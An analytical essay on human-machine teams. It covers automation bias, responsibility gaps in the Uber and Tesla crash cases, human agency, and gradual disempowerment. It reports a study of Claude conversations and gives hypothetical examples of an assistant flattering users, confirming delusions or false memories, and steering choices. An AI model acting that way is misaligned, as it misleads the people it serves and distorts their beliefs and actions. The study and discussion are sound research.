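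The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement because the talks finally have a mandate to produce something, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with limits on the rest. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations and failed. Even a strong text would have to define control. A May 2025 draft asked states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", which commits them to very little.

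### When a human check does harm

Human judgment sometimes makes the result worse, as with the border officer, although all these standards rest on the assumption that it improves the result. Suppose the fraud program recommends stopping 1,000 people's benefits and is wrong about 20 of them. An officer reviews every case, catches ten of the mistakes, and wrongly refuses 3% of the 980 correct recommendations, or about 29. The office now makes 39 mistakes instead of 20. To bring the total below 20, the officer would have to refuse fewer than ten correct recommendations, about 1%. If the program were wrong in only two of 1,000 cases and the officer still caught half of its mistakes, one wrongful refusal would cancel the benefit.

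Experts sometimes reject good advice, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did and as the doctors in the 2024 trial of GPT-4 may have done. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

One reply is that some mistakes do more harm than others. If the officer wrongly refuses to stop a payment, a fraudster keeps receiving benefits for a while, but if she wrongly approves a stop, an innocent family can't pay the rent. Suppose the office counts a wrongful stop as five times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The program alone then does 20 × 5 = 100 units of harm, and the program with the officer does 10 × 5 + 29 = 79, so the check is worth having.

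The office could also improve the check by sending the officer only the 50 cases in which the program is least certain, with enough time to read each file, and by treating a refusal as a request for more evidence instead of a final answer. This works only if the program reliably identifies its doubtful cases. The officer would not see mistakes the program made with high certainty, so the office would also need to review a random sample of the other cases.

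The calculation also assumes that the program will keep performing as it did in tests. After a faulty update or a change in the law, it might wrongly flag 5,000 families in one morning. An alert person could notice the pattern and stop the program, and preventing one such failure might make up for years of small mistakes. Automatic alarms could also catch some of these failures, but only the kinds someone had anticipated.

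## Responsibility for what a human-machine team does

When the fraud program flags an innocent woman and a hurried officer stops her benefits, "responsible" can mean four things. The program has causal responsibility because its flag led to the mistake, just as a storm can be responsible for a flood. The officer has role responsibility because checking flags is part of the job. The welfare office has legal responsibility if a court can order it to repay the woman. Moral responsibility, which makes someone deserve blame, may lie mostly with the manager who allowed only 90 seconds for each case.

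A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. The worry is mainly about moral responsibility, since the law can make people pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong.

### The argument for a gap

The argument that learning machines create such gaps has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
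2. Nobody has that control and foresight over what a learning machine does.
3. The machine cannot answer for itself.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm it does.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), illustrates the usual rule with a candle. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users have control because a manual, even an unwritten one, tells them what to expect. Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it falls into a hole. The operator did not send it there and the programmer wrote a sound program, but the rover had chosen its route using records it made on Mars. Some machines also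 learn by trial and error, and can improve only if their makers allow mistakes.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets. They also become less responsible for its choices as it learns, much as parents stop being responsible for children who have left home. The commander's orders influence the aircraft but don't determine what it does. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to take the blame.

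He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Requiring human approval doesn't entirely solve the problem. A fighter pilot may fire on an aircraft because an AI system marked it as hostile, and someone still has to be responsible for that identification.

### Whether anyone has control

The second premise is too strict if it requires people to foresee each particular mistake. In a footnote, Matthias rejects the reply that makers can predict errors statistically, because a good average does not rule out an error in any given case. But people are often responsible for risks even when they could not have said who would be hurt. If a fireworks company knows that one rocket in 10,000 flies sideways and sells a million rockets, it should expect about 100 to do so, and not knowing which 100 would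 not excuse it.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich also holds, roughly, that commanders control an outcome if it would reliably happen when they gave an order and reliably not happen when they didn't. Someone who presses a button that kills one of two strangers at random controls whether anyone dies, but not which of them. Similarly, a commander who could have kept an autonomous weapon on the ground may control whether it does harm, even without choosing its targets.

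This works best when harm is likely. If a weapon kills civilians on one mission in 1,000, harm does not reliably follow from launching it, and the commander controls only the risk. Whether the commander deserves blame then depends on whether the risk was worth taking and whether a safer option existed. If the risk was reasonable, perhaps nobody is to blame for the deaths. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. On their view, either the harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators.

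Sparrow agrees that a merely unpredictable weapon is like long-range artillery, whose commander answers for shells that land in the wrong place. But his argument applies to machines that choose for themselves in some fuller sense, which he admits is somewhat mysterious. AI agents may be getting closer to this, since a user who gives one a goal may have little idea what steps it will take. But the user and the maker usually know that they don't know what the agent will do, and they can decide how much access to give it.

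Companies are only an apparent exception to the third premise. A company cannot suffer, but when a court fines it, the people who own and run it lose money. A robot with its own insurance fund could also pay compensation, but that would not be answering for a killing in Sparrow's sense.

Many people may also be responsible at once. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. After the school strike in Minab, for example, those who kept the outdated database entry, those who cut the review teams and those who approved the target might each be responsible for part of what happened. But each person's share may look too small for anyone to act on.

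### Whether a gap would matter

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about gaps to say exactly when one occurs and why it would be bad. One concern is that people will take less care if nobody can blame them, though fines, licences and product recalls can encourage care even when nobody deserves blame. The other is Sparrow's condition that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths. If an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, it would be odd to ban it so that somebody could be blamed for the extra deaths soldiers would cause. Sparrow could reply that relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill their family members and why.

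Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a gap is by definition something missing that ought to be there, so a gap that should trouble nobody makes no sense. This is mostly an objection to the word "gap", and Königs could instead say that some harms done by machines are like natural disasters, terrible but nobody's fault.

John Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017) discussed how the law might fill the gap, but he has since argued that some gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic, as when a doctor has two dying patients and one ventilator. The doctor may feel lasting guilt whichever patient they save, and delegating the choice to a machine could lighten that guilt. But delegation could also comfort people who ought to feel guilty, such as a minister who ignored warnings and bought too few ventilators.

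Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of gap. All of them could arise in the welfare office:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, but an innocent woman lost her benefits |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain what they did and why | The officer cannot tell her why the program flagged her |
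| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | The office cannot show parliament how the program selects people |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duties beforehand and act on them | The programmers assume that officers will catch mistakes, and the officers assume that the programmers have removed them |

Königs and Danaher make a fairly good case that society can live with some culpability gaps. The other three gaps are harder to accept. A woman who blames nobody still needs to know why the program flagged her if she wants to appeal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control as a way to close all four gaps.

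### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also fall on someone who deserves little of it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of a system they barely controlled.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, had to take over in a confusing situation. They made serious mistakes, but years of reliance on automation had contributed to them.

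Teams are especially prone to this problem because a person is always nearby. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) points out that many armed forces are combining people with AI, so a debate that treats an autonomous weapon as a single independent machine may misplace responsibility.

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how the public assigns blame in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about cars with a main driver and a second driver who could take over, either of which could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second swerved into a pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the driver who had made the mistake, whether it was a person or a machine. In other stories, the main driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the second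 failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. When one was a person and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues infer that juries may be too lenient towards faulty automated cars, and suggest that regulators should set the standards instead.

Later experiments complicate this finding. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found that people blamed automation and its creators more for a crash the automation caused than they blamed a person for a similar crash. People may therefore judge a faulty machine harshly until they learn that a person was also at fault. Zhai and colleagues (2023) asked about crashes in which a distracted driver and a faulty system both failed. Participants held a professional test driver more responsible than the manufacturer, but an ordinary driver and the manufacturer about equally responsible, which suggests that blame depends partly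 on a person's role. Participants in these studies made quick judgments about short written stories, though, and a jury that hears weeks of evidence may judge differently.

### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

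The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 350 feet away. At different moments it classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had not programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to act. But the operator was streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

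Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests. It had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded what operators did, but the company rarely checked the recordings.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It also called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done too little to prevent. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

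Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Another prosecutor charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

There was no responsibility gap here, because people at Uber could have foreseen that pedestrians would cross outside crosswalks and that a lone operator would get bored. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits better, but only in part, because an operator who watches television instead of the road deserves blame. The operator's conviction was reasonably fair, but the people who had removed the other safeguards received no criminal penalty.

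### The Autopilot verdict in Florida

A Florida jury divided the blame for another crash in which a phone distracted the driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer within a lane and adjust the car's speed, but the driver had to stay attentive. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee had dropped his phone and bent to look for it as the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

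Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's pre-trial opinion mentioned a 2016 video in which Tesla used staged footage and told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In its defence, Tesla argued that McGee had accepted responsibility from the start and that his foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot.

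In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% at fault, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That left 67% for McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies that the jury put the total harm at roughly $130 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total against the company to about $243 million.

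Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But the driver and Tesla could both have behaved badly, and whether Tesla deserves punishment depends on what Tesla did.

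The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $129 million if the court counts only Tesla's share, but $390 million if it counts the full $130 million in compensation, in which case the award could stand. Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported that in November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness.

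The verdict fits Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's theory well, because the jury assigned Tesla indirect blame for how it had designed and marketed the car. It also shows that a jury can resist the tendency that worried Awad and colleagues. If Tesla wins and McGee alone takes the blame, he still won't be a clear example of a moral crumple zone, since a driver who speeds through an intersection while searching the floor has a good deal of control over what happens.

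The two cases also ended differently because one reached a criminal court and the other a civil court. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty, while a civil jury in Florida can divide fault by percentages. Uber settled, so no jury divided the fault for Herzberg's death.

### Paying for harm without proving fault

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. Suppose a carmaker could prevent crashes that do $100 million of harm by spending $50 million on a better way to keep drivers attentive. (The figures are invented.) If juries always put 33% of the fault on the company, it expects to pay $33 million, which is less than the price of the fix. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would save money by fixing the problem. Punitive damages can have the same effect. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says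 $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers has told the appeals court that such damages encourage safer products.

Tesla's supporters reply that very large awards discourage useful innovation. That does real harm if a company withdraws a feature that prevents more crashes than it causes. Drivers might also take less care when someone else pays, although they would still risk prison or death. Even so, strict liability suits ordinary products well, because the company knows the most about the machine and can spread the cost through insurance and prices. A 2024 European directive applies strict liability to software, including AI, and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law.

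Under strict liability, a family can receive compensation without learning why someone died. Strict liability is also of little use in war, because civilians can rarely sue a foreign army for an attack, and American law protects military contractors from many claims over designs that the government approved.

### Naming someone in advance

Before using a system, armed forces could instead name a person who will answer for it. International law already holds commanders responsible for crimes by troops under their effective control if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But this rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which a machine cannot do.

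Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, even without any other causal link to it. Craig Martell, the chief technology officer of the arms company Lockheed Martin, expressed a similar idea at an Axios conference in March 2026. AInauten News' *Lockheed Martin's Martell says warfare requires human-machine teamwork* (2026) summarises his principle as whoever deploys an AI system being personally responsible for it: "If it gets it wrong, my fault." The article also remarks that this is convenient for a contractor, because soldiers answer for the failures of a system the company built.

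Holding someone responsible is fairer if they agreed to it beforehand. But a person can agree to pay someone else's fine without becoming guilty of the crime, and signing a blank check for a system's actions likewise doesn't make the signer guilty of them. It also matters who signs, because a general can refuse a system or demand more tests, while a junior operator who refuses may lose a promotion. If armies ask operators to sign, they will have created a moral crumple zone, in which operators formally accept blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

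A better version would also give the named officer the power to see the test results, set the conditions of use and withdraw the system. If the system then killed civilians because of a fault that the tests had revealed, the officer would be to blame for approving it, even without having chosen the target. This fits the argument in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that accountability gaps come from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. The manufacturer should remain answerable for faults it hid or should have found, since an officer can judge a system only on the test results and what the manufacturer discloses.

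## Human agency

Naming an officer to answer for a system makes sense only if the officer's decisions are in some way their own. Critics of human-machine teams worry that people who work with capable machines may lose agency and so make fewer decisions of their own. In this debate, "agency" can mean a person's power to get things done, the feeling of being the author of an act, acting on one's own reasons, or a society's power to steer itself.

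A machine can strengthen one kind of agency while weakening another. Suppose Ana has long wanted to teach and asks an AI assistant for career advice. Its makers trained it to keep users coming back, and because Ana replies at length whenever salaries come up, it mentions them in every conversation. After a few months she applies to banks instead. The assistant writes her applications, and she gets a job she could not have got without it. Ana can now bring about more than before. But if she would have kept to her plan to teach had she noticed the steering, she is acting less on her own reasons, even though the choice may feel entirely hers. If the assistant steers a million other people in the same way, the country may run short of teachers without anyone having decided that it should.

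A friend might also have talked Ana out of teaching, and people don't usually lose their agency by listening to friends. A reasonable test of her agency is whether she would still stand by her choice if she knew how she came to make it.

### The feeling of authorship

When people press a key and a tone follows, they judge the gap between the two to be shorter than when something else moves their finger. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding and use it as an indirect measure of how strongly people feel they caused a result, because people who are asked directly may say what they think the experimenter wants to hear.

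Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used it to test how an autopilot affects the person supervising it. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at flying, monitored a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in its path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. Participants did all three steps in one block of trials. In the other blocks, the autopilot did the first step, the first two or all three. A message reported whether the command had worked 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after it took effect, and participants estimated the delay.

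The delay seemed longer the more the autopilot did, except when it was 0.75 seconds, where the level of automation made no clear difference. Participants also felt less strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre with every step the autopilot took over. They pressed the same button in three of the four settings, so the differences between those three must come from what happened before the press. People apparently feel less like they are acting when they press a button to approve a machine's choice than when they press it to carry out their own.

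The experiment was small, and differences in attention might also explain the time estimates. Choosing a heading takes attention, and people with less attention left to track time may judge a delay to be shorter. The ratings are unsurprising, because people who had done less were accurately reporting that.

Losing the sense of agency can matter for safety, even when the feeling accurately reflects a loss of control. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* notes that researchers have proposed this loss as one reason why operators cope badly when automation fails and they have to take over. The sense of agency is also easy to produce. According to the review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, people feel more in control when they can choose between several options than when they have only one. An assistant that offers three drafts of an email may therefore make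 its user feel more like the author than one that offers a single draft, even though the assistant wrote all three.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Fiona Draxler and colleagues in which people did not feel that they owned text an AI had written for them but still declared themselves its authors. It also cites a study in which young professionals said that ChatGPT took away some of their sense of accomplishment when it removed the challenge from their work. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* reports that operators' feeling of control depends partly on how reliable the system is.

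### Otto's notebook

Ana can't tell from her feeling of authorship whether her reasons are her own. One reply is that a machine can be part of her mind, so its contribution may be hers too.

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that a person's thinking can happen partly outside the head. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, which he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They base this on their parity principle, which holds that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking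 if we would readily call it thinking if it happened inside the head.

Not every reference book is part of its reader's mind. Clark and Chalmers point to four features of Otto's notebook:

1. Otto relies on it constantly and rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

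Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition is necessary. If they are right about Otto, he walks to 53rd Street for his own reasons as much as Inga does, though he could not get there without his notebook.

Clark has since applied this thinking to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He holds that humans by nature build thinking systems that combine the brain with other resources, and that recognising this should change how people see AI's threats and promises. On this view, using a chatbot to think doesn't by itself make someone less of an agent, any more than using a notebook does.

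Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with an AI assistant. The assistant differs from the notebook in at least three ways: it responds to him, a company can edit it, and it may adapt to please him.

The notebook contained only what Otto had put there, but the assistant composes sentences he has never considered, so it lacks the fourth feature. This hardly matters for an address, since Inga has also picked up plenty of facts without consciously accepting them. It matters more if Otto asks the assistant whether to sell his flat. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coin the word "midtended" for such cases, which fall between a creative process that a person steers from within and one that extends into outside tools. Otto's decision about the flat would be partly his and partly the product of a process he didn't direct.

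Now suppose the company updates the assistant overnight so that it favours museums that pay for referrals. If the assistant is part of Otto's mind, the company has altered his mind while he slept. The extended mind argument therefore makes this interference more serious than it would be if the assistant were only a tool. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* explores what the argument implies for a legal right against interference with the mind.

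Suppose Otto half remembers his doctor telling him to stop taking his pills. The doctor said no such thing, but Otto rates the assistant higher when it agrees with him, and its makers have trained it on ratings like his. It confirms the memory, and he stops taking the pills. Otto accepted the answer automatically, which is what made the notebook count as part of his mind. In someone supervising a machine, the same habit would be automation bias. An assistant's errors can therefore do more harm the more closely it resembles Otto's notebook.

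A defender of the extended mind can reply that people's own memories are also biased in their favour. People misremember quarrels this way, and nobody concludes that the memories belong to someone else. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a person's reasons are their own only if they come from inside the head. But Otto still needs some way to discover that the assistant misled him, for example through a daughter who rings the doctor.

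### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for Otto's problem in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers, including Mrinank Sharma, worked for Anthropic at the time.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish three ways an assistant can disempower someone, using the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant might distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgments by pressuring them to put economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or, if the person is short of time and asks it to write to the planners for them, it might distort their actions by misrepresenting their position. Sharma and colleagues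 point out that people can act very effectively on values that aren't really theirs, as Ana did.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A doctor has this potential too, because patients depend on the doctor's account of their illness, but it does no harm if the doctor is honest and competent. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe".

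Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or distorted actions was rarer still. Rates were much higher on personal subjects, with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showing at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

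The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In about one in 5,600, a user had acted in a way that did not reflect their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret its advice.

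The ratings are fairly rough. The researchers found that the model's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Most of the conversations involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs, perhaps because these users didn't know they had been misled. Ratings were below average only when people had visibly acted or judged against their own values, probably because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret.

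This is worrying because companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the programs that turn such preferences into a training signal, using 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. This kind of training may therefore do less damage than the thumbs-up ratings suggest, but it doesn't correct the problem.

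### What people want to hand over

People can delegate tasks without losing agency. Someone who has an AI agent book her flights because she hates doing it is acting on her own reasons. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various tasks they would want it to do. Each person considered nine of the survey's 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life.

People wanted to hand over the most to AI in travel and communication, which averaged 2.40 and 2.37 on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it). They wanted to hand over the least in mental health and emotional support, which averaged 1.51, and 32% wanted AI to do nothing in that area. Across all nine areas, only 15% of answers favoured handing over the whole task.

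Trust in the AI was closely linked to wanting it to do more. People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted it to do somewhat less, even after the researchers allowed for trust, expected savings and other differences. Concern about privacy made no clear difference. Some people evidently value doing certain things themselves, so they may not hand those things over even if AI improves.

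Wheeler and colleagues also asked how people would want AI to do the task. They conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before booking. The written answers only partly support this conclusion. About a quarter wanted AI both to assist them and to do things by itself, but just 9% explicitly asked to review, approve or override its work. The others may have taken that control for granted or not thought about it.

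Communication was among the areas survey respondents were most willing to hand over, yet the users who regretted their actions in Sharma and colleagues' study had often sent messages that Claude wrote. Communication is a broad category that includes both moving a dentist's appointment and breaking up with someone. Respondents were also predicting what they would want from imaginary agents, and some might choose differently after sending a message they regret.

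### A society's power to steer itself

A society could lose control over its future even if everyone delegated only what they wanted to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this control as people's ability, through their institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. People can have this control without supervising every action or understanding every machine.

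Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this ability without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will increasingly do what people do for them, and competition will push firms and states to let it.
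3. As institutions need people less, people will have less influence over them.
4. People can't count on one institution to correct another, because the same pressures act on all of them.
5. People could therefore lose control of their societies permanently.

History supports the first premise. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Rulers have also needed police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and often listen to them less. But need doesn't fully explain why states treat people well. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and many states pay generous pensions to people who no longer work. The danger depends on how much of this good treatment would continue if people were no longer needed, and nobody has seen a society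 in which almost everyone was economically unnecessary.

The fourth premise is a reply to the hope that governments will simply tax AI and share out the money. Brynjolfsson warns in "The Turing Trap" that people who live on such payments have little leverage. Kulveit and colleagues add that the state would gain leverage over the recipients just when it has less reason to listen to them. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more power over what they read.

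People might stay rich but have less and less say, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would be unable to afford necessities because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. Davidson accepts that this could leave a few people with enormous power, but doubts that those few would also lose control unless their AI systems were misaligned, pursuing goals their owners did not share. He argues that leaders with honest AI advisers would see the danger and have strong reason to cooperate against it.

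Owners do sometimes lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Defenders of their argument also mention the British monarch, who no longer controls the taxes that officials still collect in the monarch's name. Critics answer that kings lost their powers largely through civil war and revolution, which is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual loss of power. Davidson's objection weakens the claim that *everyone* would lose power, but the majority would have no more say under a handful of owners than under machines.

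Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves. By the standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a society could hand over many decisions for this reason without losing its agency, as long as it could take them back. Similarly, a patient keeps control over her life when she lets a surgeon operate, but she would lose much of it if she signed away the right to refuse any future operation.

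Another objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as the force that drives history and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, with feedback that only makes things worse. In reality, people form movements and fight over new technologies, and these conflicts could slow, reverse or redirect the process. This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the scenario unfolds, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that firms that profit from replacing people will use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI could help states predict and suppress protest.

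Davidson thinks it may be best to deal with such problems as they emerge, when people will understand them better and have powerful AI to help. But strikes and tax revolts work because employers need workers and governments need money. If people wait until institutions no longer need them, they may understand the problem but have no means left to solve it. Resistance of the kind Jedlička expects therefore has a better chance if it comes early.

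Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest limiting what AI may decide or own, but expect such limits to delay disempowerment at best, because countries that give up the benefits of AI may fall behind those that don't. They also propose AI delegates that would argue for ordinary citizens' interests, which would help only if the delegates were more faithful than Otto's assistant. Their most practical suggestion is to keep measuring people's influence, for instance by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make. That could give people some warning while they still have enough influence to act.

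## Dependence on machines

People can take a decision back from a machine only if they can still manage without it. Using a machine does not by itself threaten that ability. A clinic that uses a program to read X-rays relies on the program, but depends on it only if doing without it would be impossible or very difficult. If the clinic's radiologists could take over tomorrow with little extra difficulty, the clinic does not depend on the program.

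The clinic could become dependent in three ways. Its radiologists might get worse at spotting fractures after years of letting the program look first, so the clinic would need the program's skill. Its supplier might store the scans in a format that no other product can open, which would tie the clinic to that supplier. Or rival clinics might use such programs to read scans so cheaply that the clinic would go out of business without one, even if it had excellent radiologists and many suppliers to choose from.

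Dependence on a skill is easy to confuse with ordinary help. Suppose a radiologist used to read 80 of every 100 scans correctly. She reads 95 correctly with the program, but after five years of using it she would manage only 70 by herself. (The figures are invented.) If the program breaks down, her score falls by 25 points. Fifteen of those points are help she no longer gets, and ten are skill she has lost. Write *T* for her score with the machine, *H*₀ for her score alone before she started using it, and *H*₁ for her score alone now. Then

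*T* − *H*₁ = (*T* − *H*₀) + (*H*₀ − *H*₁).

The first bracket is augmentation and the second is deskilling. An experiment that compares people with and without a machine in a single afternoon cannot detect deskilling that takes years.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how skilled people come to depend on machines. It mainly concerns industrial plants, where designers often saw the operator as unreliable and automated as much as they could. As in Licklider's "humanly extended machine", the operator was left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. These were usually watching the system and taking over when it failed.

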